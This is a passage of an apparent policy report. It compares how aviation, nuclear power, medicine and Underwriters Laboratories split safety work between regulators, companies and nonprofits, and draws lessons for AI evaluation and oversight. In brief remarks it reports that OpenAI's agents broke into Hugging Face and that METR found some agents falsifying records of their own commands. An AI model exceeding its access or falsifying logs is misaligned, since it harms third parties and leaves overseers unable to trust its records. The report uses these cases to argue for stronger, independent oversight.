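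The Forum could fix most of these problems by rewriting the rules. Bak-Coleman also says that an evaluator may soften its findings to be invited back, which would be much harder to fix. No declaration by the evaluator can remove that pressure while the developer controls future access. But he goes too far when he describes the evaluations as clearly captured. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do.

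### Underwriters Laboratories as a model

Most of this work on standards has relied on volunteers, donors and governments. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and many other products, is funded differently. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who wanted to know which devices were likely to start fires. UL moved its commercial testing into a for-profit company in 2012 and now consists of three organisations.

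| Organisation | Legal form | Work | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL Research Institutes | Nonprofit | Studies hazards, such as battery fires | The UL group's commercial income, and grants |
| UL Standards & Engagement | Nonprofit | Writes safety standards | Dividends and share sales from UL Solutions |
| UL Solutions | Company listed on the stock market | Tests, inspects and certifies products | Fees, mostly from manufacturers |

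Electric bicycles show how the three UL organizations work together. Researchers at UL Research Institutes study how lithium-ion batteries catch fire and how the fires spread. UL Standards & Engagement publishes UL 2849, a standard for the bicycles' electrical systems. In 2023, New York City banned the sale of electric bicycles that an accredited laboratory hadn't certified to that standard. Manufacturers who wanted to sell there then had to pay UL Solutions or one of its competitors to test their bicycles.

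Some of the money returns to the nonprofits. UL Solutions had revenue of $2.87 billion in 2024. When it went public that April, UL Standards & Engagement sold about $946 million of its shares but kept a large majority of them. It also receives dividends, which at the 2025 rate of 13 cents a share each quarter come to $52 million a year for every 100 million shares, nearly seven times what AVERI had raised by January 2026.

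This creates a conflict of interest. A nonprofit that writes safety standards benefits when those standards require more testing, because it controls a company that sells the tests. It might require unnecessary tests or prefer methods that suit UL Solutions' laboratories. This problem is limited because manufacturers, officials and other interested groups sit on the committees that write the standards, and because rival laboratories such as Intertek can certify products against them. But competition between laboratories also lets manufacturers look for a lenient one, as drivers did with New York's emissions tests.

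People in AI evaluation know this model well. Sean McGregor, a co-founder of AVERI, used to run the digital safety institute at UL Research Institutes. An AI version would need many more customers than the frontier developers. Suppose it costs $3 million a year to write new questions for a test suite, check them and pay experts to answer them. If six developers each test five models a year, the fee for each test has to include $100,000 to cover that cost. If insurers, laws or large buyers also prompted 3,000 tests of AI products a year, each fee would have to include only about $1,000.

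The nonprofit would also need continuing funding, because AI tests stop being useful much sooner than electrical ones. A manufacturer that redesigns a toaster to pass UL's standard has probably made it safer, but a developer that trains a model on the test questions may only have made it better at answering them. The nonprofit would therefore have to keep some questions private and replace them regularly, whereas UL can publish its whole standard and use it for years.

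It would be safer if the nonprofit didn't own a testing company. It could license its tests to any accredited evaluator on the same terms and withdraw the licence from any that leaked the questions or came under a developer's control. A fixed yearly fee from every licensed evaluator would be better than a charge for each test, which would still give the nonprofit a reason to demand more testing. A one-off payment, like the one Apollo's nonprofit received for its intellectual property, would also avoid that incentive but wouldn't fund new questions every year. The standards body that the AI industry has proposed would need the same separation from the companies that sell the tests.

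## How aviation and nuclear power divide safety work

Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to settle who writes safety standards, who tests against them and who pays. Stein and colleagues ranked both near the top for government involvement, yet companies and nonprofits still do much of the work. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactors. The table shows who else takes part.

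| Job | Aircraft | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | The FAA, which relies on technical standards from nonprofits such as RTCA | The NRC, which relies on engineering codes from professional societies |
| Gather evidence | Manufacturers and FAA inspectors | Operators, NRC inspectors, and visiting teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) |
| Judge it | The FAA, or manufacturers' employees who act for it | The NRC in public, INPO in private |
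| Investigate failures | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB); NASA collects reports of near misses | Mostly the NRC and the operator |
| Pay | Taxpayers fund the agencies; manufacturers pay their own staff | Operators, through NRC fees, INPO dues and premiums to a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) |

### How an aircraft gets approved

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains the three approvals an airliner needs before it can carry passengers. A type certificate approves the design, and a production certificate lets the manufacturer build it. Each finished aircraft then gets an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Airlines can't operate an aircraft without this last certificate, so the FAA has great power over manufacturers when it chooses to use it.

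The FAA writes the legal requirements but leaves much of the technical detail to nonprofits. One of them, RTCA, founded in 1935, brings together manufacturers, airlines and officials to write standards for aircraft electronics and software. Its funding comes mostly from membership fees and document sales. Its software standard, DO-178C, is stricter when a failure could do more harm, with 71 objectives for software that could cause a crash and 26 for software whose failure would be a minor problem. RTCA doesn't certify aircraft or run a testing business, so it gains little from making the standard longer than necessary.

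DO-178C works because engineers can write down what the software should do, then trace each requirement to a piece of code and a test. Nobody can do this for a large language model, which learns its behaviour in training. An AI standard can still specify how to run a test or report the results, as STREAM does, but a model that passes may misbehave in ways nobody thought to test.

The FAA also relies on outside experts to update its rules, and it can lose that help. According to AIN's *GAO* (2026), an article in the aviation trade press, Congress's auditors warned in May that the FAA might miss a 2027 deadline for electric engine standards. The Trump administration had sidelined the advisory committee that Congress gave the job.

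### Manufacturers' employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every design and aircraft itself. In 2021, its certification service had about 1,350 employees and $260 million a year to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets some companies' employees run tests, judge the results and issue certificates on its behalf. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2015) counted about 80 organisations with delegated powers.

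Boeing's ODA unit, whose members act on the FAA's behalf, has more than 1,000 people, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, a 2024 review by outside experts. The FAA's Seattle certification office, which mainly oversees Boeing, had about 40 people in 2021, or roughly one official for every 25 members of the unit. The law treats the unit's members as independent of Boeing while they do this work, but Boeing still pays them and decides who gets promoted.

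The FAA argues that delegation frees its engineers to concentrate on new and dangerous features. American regulators have delegated some of this work since the 1920s, and the safety record over most of that time is good. Deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures that the Senate Commerce Committee cites. Delegation didn't prevent this improvement, although many other things contributed to it.

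### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

In 2012, Boeing asked the FAA to approve the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, a design from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS would push the nose down, reset five seconds after the pilots corrected it, and push again.

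Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the tail in March 2016, after test flights had begun. That September, the FAA let a unit within Boeing approve the flight control computer, including the logic of MCAS. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in early 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. In January 2019, FAA staff received their first full account of how MCAS worked. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed that March, killing 157 people.

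Members of Boeing's unit had been complaining about pressure for years. In a 2016 survey, almost 40% of those who responded said they had experienced it. The unit carried out seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019 and found no violations of the rules against undue pressure. In November 2018, however, the FAA opened a formal case against Boeing, citing five complaints from unit members.

Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. An expert committee set up by the transport secretary considered delegation appropriate and effective, and doubted that treating the MAX as an entirely new design would have made it safer. Majority staff on the House transport committee blamed conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the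 process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The inspector general also found that Boeing's unit wasn't independent enough.

It seems to have mattered most that the FAA handed over the judgement of MCAS, a new system, before its own engineers understood it. MCAS worked as designed, but Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise a faulty activation and correct it within seconds. Meeting a software standard doesn't show whether such an assumption about people is right. Boeing also kept information from the FAA. In 2021, it agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty in a deal to defer prosecution on a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

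FAA officials made a serious mistake of their own after the first crash. They estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet and cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the acceptable rate. But they let it keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came before the new version was ready. China and the European Union then grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Having several regulators with the power to stop flights helped because the FAA reacted too slowly.

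Delegation works when the regulator understands the product well enough to notice what the manufacturer has left out, and can take the work back. AI doesn't meet either condition very well. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise to challenge developers on some risks, but it has no power to stop a release. In the United States, a developer doesn't need a federal licence to release a model, so the government has no licence to withdraw. The developer's safety team has much the same conflict of interest as Boeing's unit, but no legal duty to act for the government.

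### The 2020 reform and its results so far

The U.S. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Elias describes several changes to delegation:

- The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's ODA unit.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a member's work breaks the law.
- The FAA can fine a manufacturer up to $1 million each time it fails to disclose safety-critical information about a design.
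- The FAA can't delegate a system's safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.
- The FAA can't reward its own staff for meeting certification deadlines.

Congress also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers and other experts, and repealed parts of a 2018 law that had required the FAA to make full use of delegation.

Congress gave the FAA 30 days to convene an expert panel on Boeing's unit, but the panel first met in March 2023, more than two years later. Its members took part in over 250 interviews and read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The panel found that reorganising the unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Boeing described safety as its top priority,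 but product safety made up only about 4% of its annual incentive award for 2022. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency agrees with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which are for Boeing.

In January 2024, a month before the experts reported, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737-9 at about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Factory workers had removed the plug during a repair, and someone had put it back without the bolts that hold it in place. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* attributes the accident to inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing. It also criticises the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

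The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing over three years, when its policy required 54, according to the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). But inspectors often chose what to examine based on their own experience, seldom visited outside the weekday first shift, and had no complete list of the processes they had already checked. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, so 300 audits can easily miss an important one.

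After the NTSB criticised the FAA in 2025, the FAA said it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing, CBS News reported. The FAA has since returned some of Boeing's powers. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the FAA announced that production quality had been comparable whoever issued the certificates, and returned the job to Boeing for all aircraft of both types (FAA, 2026).

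This was a sensible way to find out whether a company deserved more trust, and much better than in 2024, when the inspector general found that the FAA had no criteria for returning delegated powers. But Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own. Checking a finished aircraft also differs from judging a new flight control system, which is where the MAX approval failed. The inspector general's page on its 2021 report still lists two recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on new versions of existing designs. AI evaluators face a similar problem whenever a developer describes a new model as a minor update.

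A government could adapt the alternating-week arrangement to AI by running the safety tests itself on every second model and comparing its findings with the developer's. Learning anything from the comparison would take much longer than in aviation, though, because Boeing delivers hundreds of aircraft a year and an AI developer releases only a few major models.

The FAA is also short of staff in some offices. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress that a third of the inspector posts were vacant in the office that oversees United Airlines. Inspectors sometimes worked remotely when they should have inspected in person. These inspectors check airlines' maintenance rather than new designs, but the shortage suggests that a new AI regulator might struggle to hire hundreds of specialists quickly.

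### Investigators who can blame the regulator

The NTSB could criticise the FAA over the door plug because Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s. Taxpayers fund its staff of about 400. It can demand documents and testimony, and it publishes its conclusions. Manufacturers and airlines, which know the equipment best, supply engineers to help with an investigation, but only the NTSB decides the probable cause. It can't write rules or punish anyone. In the door plug case it issued 19 new recommendations, 11 of them to the FAA, which must answer each one but may reject it.

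Separating the investigator from the regulator is useful because a regulator that investigates an accident may have to judge its own earlier decisions. A separate investigator also has little reason to protect the industry's reputation or hurry an aircraft back into service.

No one who investigates AI incidents has powers equivalent to the NTSB's. The NTSB can investigate an accident involving a Boeing aircraft without Boeing's consent, but METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only on terms that OpenAI accepted.

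An accident investigator's legal powers don't help if nobody kept the evidence. Boeing couldn't produce a record of who had removed the door plug, and the cockpit recorder had overwritten its recording of the accident. AI companies can log far more than an aircraft does, but METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their own commands. An AI accident investigator would therefore need logs that neither the agents nor the developer's staff could change undetected, and the legal right to read them.

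### Near misses and the people who report them

Accidents are too rare to reveal every danger, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after misunderstanding the approach in the same way, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

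The FAA first set up its own reporting scheme but soon realised that pilots wouldn't confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, it asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA receives the reports, removes anything that would identify the reporter, and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

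Airlines also volunteer data from their aircraft. FAA officials told Congress that they had moved more than 30 million of these digital flight records to a new system that helps them spot trends.

Confidential reporting depends on the reporter being hard to identify. NASA can describe a mistake at a busy airport without revealing which of thousands of pilots made it. A report about an unusual failure in a very large training run might identify a single company, and perhaps a team of ten people. A similar system for AI would have to hold some reports back until several developers had seen the same problem, or publish only the general lesson. It would also need a law that lets employees report despite their confidentiality agreements. Someone other than the developers would have to run it, and a nonprofit could if it had no power to punish and didn't depend on the developers for access.

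### The nuclear regulator

The NRC leaves fewer safety decisions to the staff of the companies it regulates than the FAA does. It licenses each reactor, initially for up to 40 years, and can order it to shut down. It has traditionally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They can go almost anywhere without an appointment, and the NRC moves them after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the operator. Specialists from NRC offices also inspect the plants. The NRC rates findings green, white, yellow or red in order of increasing seriousness, publishes most of them, and inspects a plant more heavily as its results get worse.

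The operators pay for nearly all of this. Congress requires the NRC to recover most of its budget from fees, and the annual fee is more than $5 million per operating reactor. But an operator can't choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report, so the arrangement resembles the central fund in the Gujarat experiment rather than a client-pays system.

Resident inspectors are affordable when there are few sites to watch. The United States has about 95 reactors at fewer than 60 sites, and even fewer frontier AI developers. A few dozen people could staff a permanent team at each of the six companies in the White House accord. Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI already do something similar, though only by invitation. They have more to keep up with than an inspector at a power plant, because a reactor changes little from year to year, while an AI company may change its models,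 safeguards and tools within a month.

A government inspector also needs protection from politicians. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June, he dismissed one of its commissioners. A regulator funded by fees doesn't have to please its licensees to get paid, but politicians can still pressure it to approve the licensees' plans.

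### Why nuclear operators accept criticism from one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open. The accident released little radiation, but every American nuclear operator then faced expensive new rules and public distrust. A similar valve failure had occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The staff there recovered in time, but nobody made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island learned from it.

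The industry founded INPO that December, partly so that operators would hear about each other's mistakes. INPO is a nonprofit to which every operator of an American commercial reactor belongs and pays dues, and industry executives sit on its board. About every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each plant watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It gives its findings to the company's chief executive, and at a private yearly meeting the chief executives learn how one another's plants did.

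INPO keeps its ratings secret because engineers are more likely to admit a weakness to visiting colleagues if they don't expect it to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. NRC staff can see INPO's evaluations, but the public can't, including people who live beside a plant. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports that a campaign group had requested.

Peer pressure alone didn't always get plants to change. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't make the changes INPO wanted. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric a harsh criticism of its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, argues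 that INPO's influence depends on a regulator's backing.

The operators also share the cost of accidents. NEIL, which they own together, insures them against damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It expects them to belong to INPO, inspects plants itself, and charges higher premiums for plants with poor INPO ratings. After a very large loss, NEIL can demand extra premiums from all its members, so each has a reason to want the others to run their plants well.

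A separate federal scheme covers harm to the public. Each site carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors, this can raise about $15 billion. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

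If the six companies in the White House accord each made the same $158 million promise, they would raise less than $1 billion. Each would have to promise $2.5 billion to match the nuclear fund. Several could afford that, but no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. Some proposals for AI insurance would spread the cost.

Developers may still share some of the damage to their reputations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but all six companies signed the accord about two months later. However, AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators did in 1979, when most were local monopolies whose prices the states controlled. A utility lost no customers by telling another how it had fixed a valve. An AI developer that explains how it trains or monitors its models might help a competitor overtake it. It might also gain customers if that competitor has an embarrassing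 failure.

The Frontier Model Forum is AI's closest equivalent to INPO, but it doesn't send teams to inspect its members or rate them against each other. It could start doing both with its few members. Without a regulator that can close a badly run company, however, the developer with the worst rating could ignore the rating or leave the Forum.

### What the regulator and the peer reviewers missed at Davis-Besse

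In March 2002, workers repairing Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, and it was not designed to do that alone. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

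The leak had probably lasted for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. Deposits also covered parts of the lid and prevented a proper inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, treated these signs mostly as separate maintenance problems.

After inspectors found cracked nozzles at other plants, the NRC asked operators in August 2001 to show that theirs were sound. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had driven much of this decision, though the NRC's chairman disagreed.

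The NRC's task force on the incident thought the damage had been preventable. It concluded that the NRC, the plant and the industry had failed to follow up properly on what they knew from other plants, and that the NRC had failed to put together the information it had about Davis-Besse. The NRC's routine ratings of the plant had been green. An inspector who saw a clogged filter and an official who read about cracked nozzles could each have missed the danger without the other's information.

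INPO's teams had visited the plant too. Because INPO's evaluations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the teams overlooked the corrosion or raised concerns that FirstEnergy ignored. Either way, the visits didn't get it repaired. INPO was well suited to catch such a problem, since it employed experienced plant engineers and existed partly to spread lessons between plants. But teams that visit every two years depend heavily on what the plant's staff show them, and good results on earlier visits can make everyone less suspicious.

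FirstEnergy had also misled the regulator. The NRC fined it $5.45 million in 2005, and the company agreed the next year to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, admitting that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. The plant stayed closed for two years. FirstEnergy later claimed on its NEIL insurance, using a consultant's report that suggested the hole had formed quickly, shortly before workers found it. This contradicted the company's earlier explanation to the NRC, and the NRC demanded to know which account was right. Insurers can strengthen oversight by asking hard questions, but making a claim gives a company a new reason to describe events in its own favour.

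The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had a licence that the NRC could suspend, mature engineering codes, experienced peer reviewers and an insurer with money at risk. But the NRC, the reviewers and the insurer all relied to some extent on FirstEnergy's description of a reactor lid that nobody had cleaned and examined thoroughly. An AI developer could likewise hire an auditor, join a peer review scheme and buy insurance, and still be no safer if the auditor, reviewers and insurer all worked from the developer's own risk report. To avoid this, at least one of them would have to choose and read its own sample of the raw records.

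## How medicine divides safety work

At Davis-Besse, everyone relied on the owner's account of a reactor lid that nobody had examined properly. Drug regulators constantly face a similar difficulty because most of the evidence about a new drug comes from the company that wants to sell it. Medicine divides the checking among companies, nonprofits and public bodies.

| Checker | Work | Usual legal form | Who chooses it | Who pays |
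|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract research organisation (CRO) | Runs drug trials | Company | Drug company | Drug company |
| Ethics board | Decides whether a trial treats its volunteers acceptably | University or hospital committee, or company | Researchers or drug company | Its own institution, or drug company |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Decides whether a drug is safe and effective | Government agency | Nobody; the law requires it | Taxpayers and industry fees |
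| Notified body | Certifies medical devices in the EU | Mostly companies | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Joint Commission | Inspects and accredits hospitals | Nonprofit | Hospital | Hospital |
| Cochrane | Reviews the evidence on treatments | Nonprofit | It picks its own subjects | Governments, charities, library subscriptions |

### Private trials and a public judge

A company that develops a drug, known as the sponsor, first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people in the United States, the sponsor must get an ethics board's approval and send its plans to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. In September 2026, the FDA launched a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions to start human trials sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The pilot mostly changes the preparation before the 30-day review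 (Wicks, 2026, *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*).

Sponsors hire contract research organisations (CROs) to find doctors and volunteers, monitor trials and analyse samples. According to *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliot, 2006), the share of clinical trials conducted at universities fell from 63% in 1994 to 26% in 2004, and most of the work moved to CROs.

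A CRO has the same reason as a commercial AI evaluator to please its client, but the FDA decides whether to accept its results. The FDA normally receives the results for each patient, runs its own analyses, and can inspect the trial sites. In 2021, it rejected studies by two Indian CROs, Synchron and Panexcell, that had tested whether generic drugs behave in the body like the originals. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2021), the FDA's concerns came from its inspections and from its analysis of data that the CROs had produced for several applications. A sponsor usually sees only its own study, so it is much less likely to notice a suspicious pattern across a CRO's work.

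The sponsors also suffered from these failures. They had to repeat every study that an approval depended on, and more than 100 generic drug applications lost the rating that allows substitution for the original, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. A sponsor therefore has a good reason to avoid a CRO that might invent results. An AI developer has no comparable reason to avoid a careless evaluator, because no regulator can reject the tests and make the developer wait for new ones.

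The FDA can be slow, though. It inspected another Indian CRO, Raptim, between 2019 and 2023 but didn't tell the industry until March 2025 that Raptim had "created and caused the submission of falsified in vitro data" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Finds Significant Bioequivalence Concerns in Raptim Studies*). An FDA presentation lists six CROs that the agency has publicly named over unreliable data since 2011, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

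Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, with a fee of more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. Like the companies that pay the NRC's fees, they can't choose a different regulator. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar mix of public money and industry fees to fund AI safety institutes and outside auditors. But the FDA accepted deadlines in return for the fees. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although the FDA disputed some of their data.

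A public regulator can also ignore warnings. The FDA approved the antibiotic Ketek in 2004 despite reports of fraud in a large trial and concerns among its own staff. An employee of the CRO monitoring the trial had noticed signs of fraud, and the trial's commercial ethics board, Copernicus, had received 83 notices of violations but had not told the FDA. Reports of liver failure and deaths followed within two years.

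### Commercial and nonprofit ethics boards

An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, reads the plan for a trial and the volunteers' consent form. It can reject the trial or demand changes if the risks are unreasonable or the form doesn't explain them. Universities and hospitals ran nearly all the early boards, and most members were unpaid colleagues of the researchers.

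The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied how much research on investigational drugs goes to review boards outside the institutions that sponsor or conduct it. GAO calls these boards independent, whether they are companies or nonprofits. They reviewed 25% of the research in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). WCG and Advarra, two companies owned by private equity firms, did about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021, or roughly 44% of the total. The pandemic may have exaggerated the shift, because it stopped much of the research at universities and hospitals.

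Speed is one of the main attractions of independent boards. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks to approve a trial, while two boards at research institutions took about 18. Independent boards can pay their members and meet several times a week. Experts also told GAO that private investment had paid for better-trained staff, though most worried that pursuing profit or speed might make boards less attentive to possible harm.

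In a 2006 debate with Lemmens and Elliott, Emanuel argued that a review board's tax status was a poor guide to its quality. He pointed out that university boards review their own colleagues' work, and that their universities want the money and prestige that trials bring. The government had suspended research at several famous universities, and four of the first eight organisations to win full accreditation were commercial boards. Lemmens and Elliott replied that a commercial board gets all its income from companies that want approval, and that a company can go to another board if the first is too strict.

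Some of Emanuel's evidence was wrong. He wrote that federal regulators had asked a commercial board, Western, to re-review trials at universities in trouble. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, asked the head of the federal office, who said the office had never made such a request. They also called Emanuel's claim that the office had never suspended a commercial board misleading, because the office regulates institutions rather than boards. But Emanuel was right that nobody had directly compared the quality of the two types of board.

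GAO found a similar gap 17 years later. The FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year from 2010 to 2021 and found its most serious class of violation in 4% of all inspections and 7% of those at independent boards. This is weak evidence that independent boards are worse, since the FDA doesn't pick boards at random and often cites them for poor minutes or missing written procedures. A board with good records can still make bad decisions. Neither federal agency had worked out how to measure whether boards protect volunteers.

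Lemmens and Elliott preferred the approach of the Swiss canton of Basel. A scandal there had revealed that the director of a contract research organization also ran the local branch of the commercial board that approved his trials. The authorities gave approved boards exclusive jurisdiction, so that sponsors could no longer look for a lenient one, and declined to approve any commercial boards. Exclusive jurisdiction would also work for AI evaluators, and it wouldn't require anyone to decide whether nonprofits are more honest than for-profit firms.

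### The undercover test

In 2008 and 2009, the US Government Accountability Office invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. It asked three independent review boards to approve a plan to test the device on people. One unanimously approved the plan and called the device "probably very safe". Staff at the other two called the plan "awful" and the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", according to *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009).

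The board that approved the plan accepted GAO's false statement that the FDA had cleared the device. A quick search of the FDA's database would have found no record of clearance. The board asked for a simpler consent form but never asked for the results of the animal tests that GAO claimed to have done.

GAO also set up a fake ethics board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for a trial involving surgery, and five others enquired. The government registered the fake board without checking whether it was real. Three officials handled about 600 registrations and related applications a month.

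The test shows how much boards can differ, which matters when clients can choose among them, because an unscrupulous company needs only one lenient board. It doesn't show that commercial boards are worse than nonprofit ones. GAO approached no university boards, and it deliberately chose three independent boards with light paperwork. Two of the three did their job well, though they had the same commercial incentives as the third.

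The FDA soon sent Coast, the careless board, a warning letter, and CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported its closure that same month. Exposure can evidently put a small private checker out of business, but exposing Coast took an undercover operation.

### Who owns the boards

Private equity firms have since combined ethics boards with other businesses. A New York Times investigation from October 2025, republished by Swissinfo as *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*, reported that WCG had bought 31 companies that help with trials, for example by recruiting volunteers. WCG now earns more from helping drug companies conduct trials than from reviewing the trials.

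The parent of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk invested in WCG in late 2019. WCG reviewed 17 of Novo's trials from 2012 until the investment, and at least 46 in the six years after it. Some of the increase may reflect Novo's search for new uses of the drug it sells as Ozempic. The reviews are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether WCG was lenient with Novo's trials. WCG has told the US financial regulator that it keeps its commercial interests separate from its ethics reviews. Several former employees of Advarra described quotas for processing consent forms, which Advarra denies.

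The investigation also describes an Advarra-approved trial in which researchers didn't tell 274 volunteers that genetic tests had shown they were at higher risk of brain injury from the drug. Two of them died. Advarra replied that boards in other countries had approved the same plan, which makes it hard to blame the decision on Advarra's owners.

Five of the independent boards that GAO closely examined bar anyone involved in the company's business operations from membership. This rule is a sensible minimum for an AI evaluator that also sells monitoring software, but it doesn't help much if the whole company depends on the same few clients, as WCG's critics fear.

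### Registered plans and second opinions

Outsiders have used the FDA's files to discover how misleading published research can be. A 2008 paper by Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials, which companies had registered with the agency, with what appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%.

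One remedy is to make researchers state in advance what they will measure. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't on a public register before they enrolled patients, and American law has required registration of many trials since 2007. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome. Registration makes it much harder to test ten outcomes and report the one that looks best, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

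Cochrane, a British charity founded in 1993, combines the results of many trials to judge whether a treatment works. It takes no money from drug or device companies for its reviews, and most authors of each review must have no relevant financial conflicts. Governments and charities have paid for much of the work because everyone benefits from a good review but few people would pay for one. This leaves Cochrane vulnerable if those funders withdraw. In 2023, the British government's health research funder stopped paying for Cochrane's review groups in the UK, and many of them closed.

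Cochrane's best-known dispute concerned the flu drug Tamiflu, which the British government had spent £424 million stockpiling. In 2009, the reviewers realised that a claim about preventing complications rested on an analysis of ten trials, eight of which had never been published in full. The manufacturer, Roche, took about four years to hand over its complete reports. The reviewers used them to conclude in 2014 that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

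Other scientists analysed trial data the next year and concluded that Tamiflu did reduce hospital admissions among people who really had flu. A foundation with a grant from Roche funded that work. Readers could at least see where the two groups disagreed, including on whether to count patients who tested negative for flu. Readers of AI evaluations could see such disagreements too if a second team could get the full records. With only the published summary, that team would mostly repeat the first team's choices.

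### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

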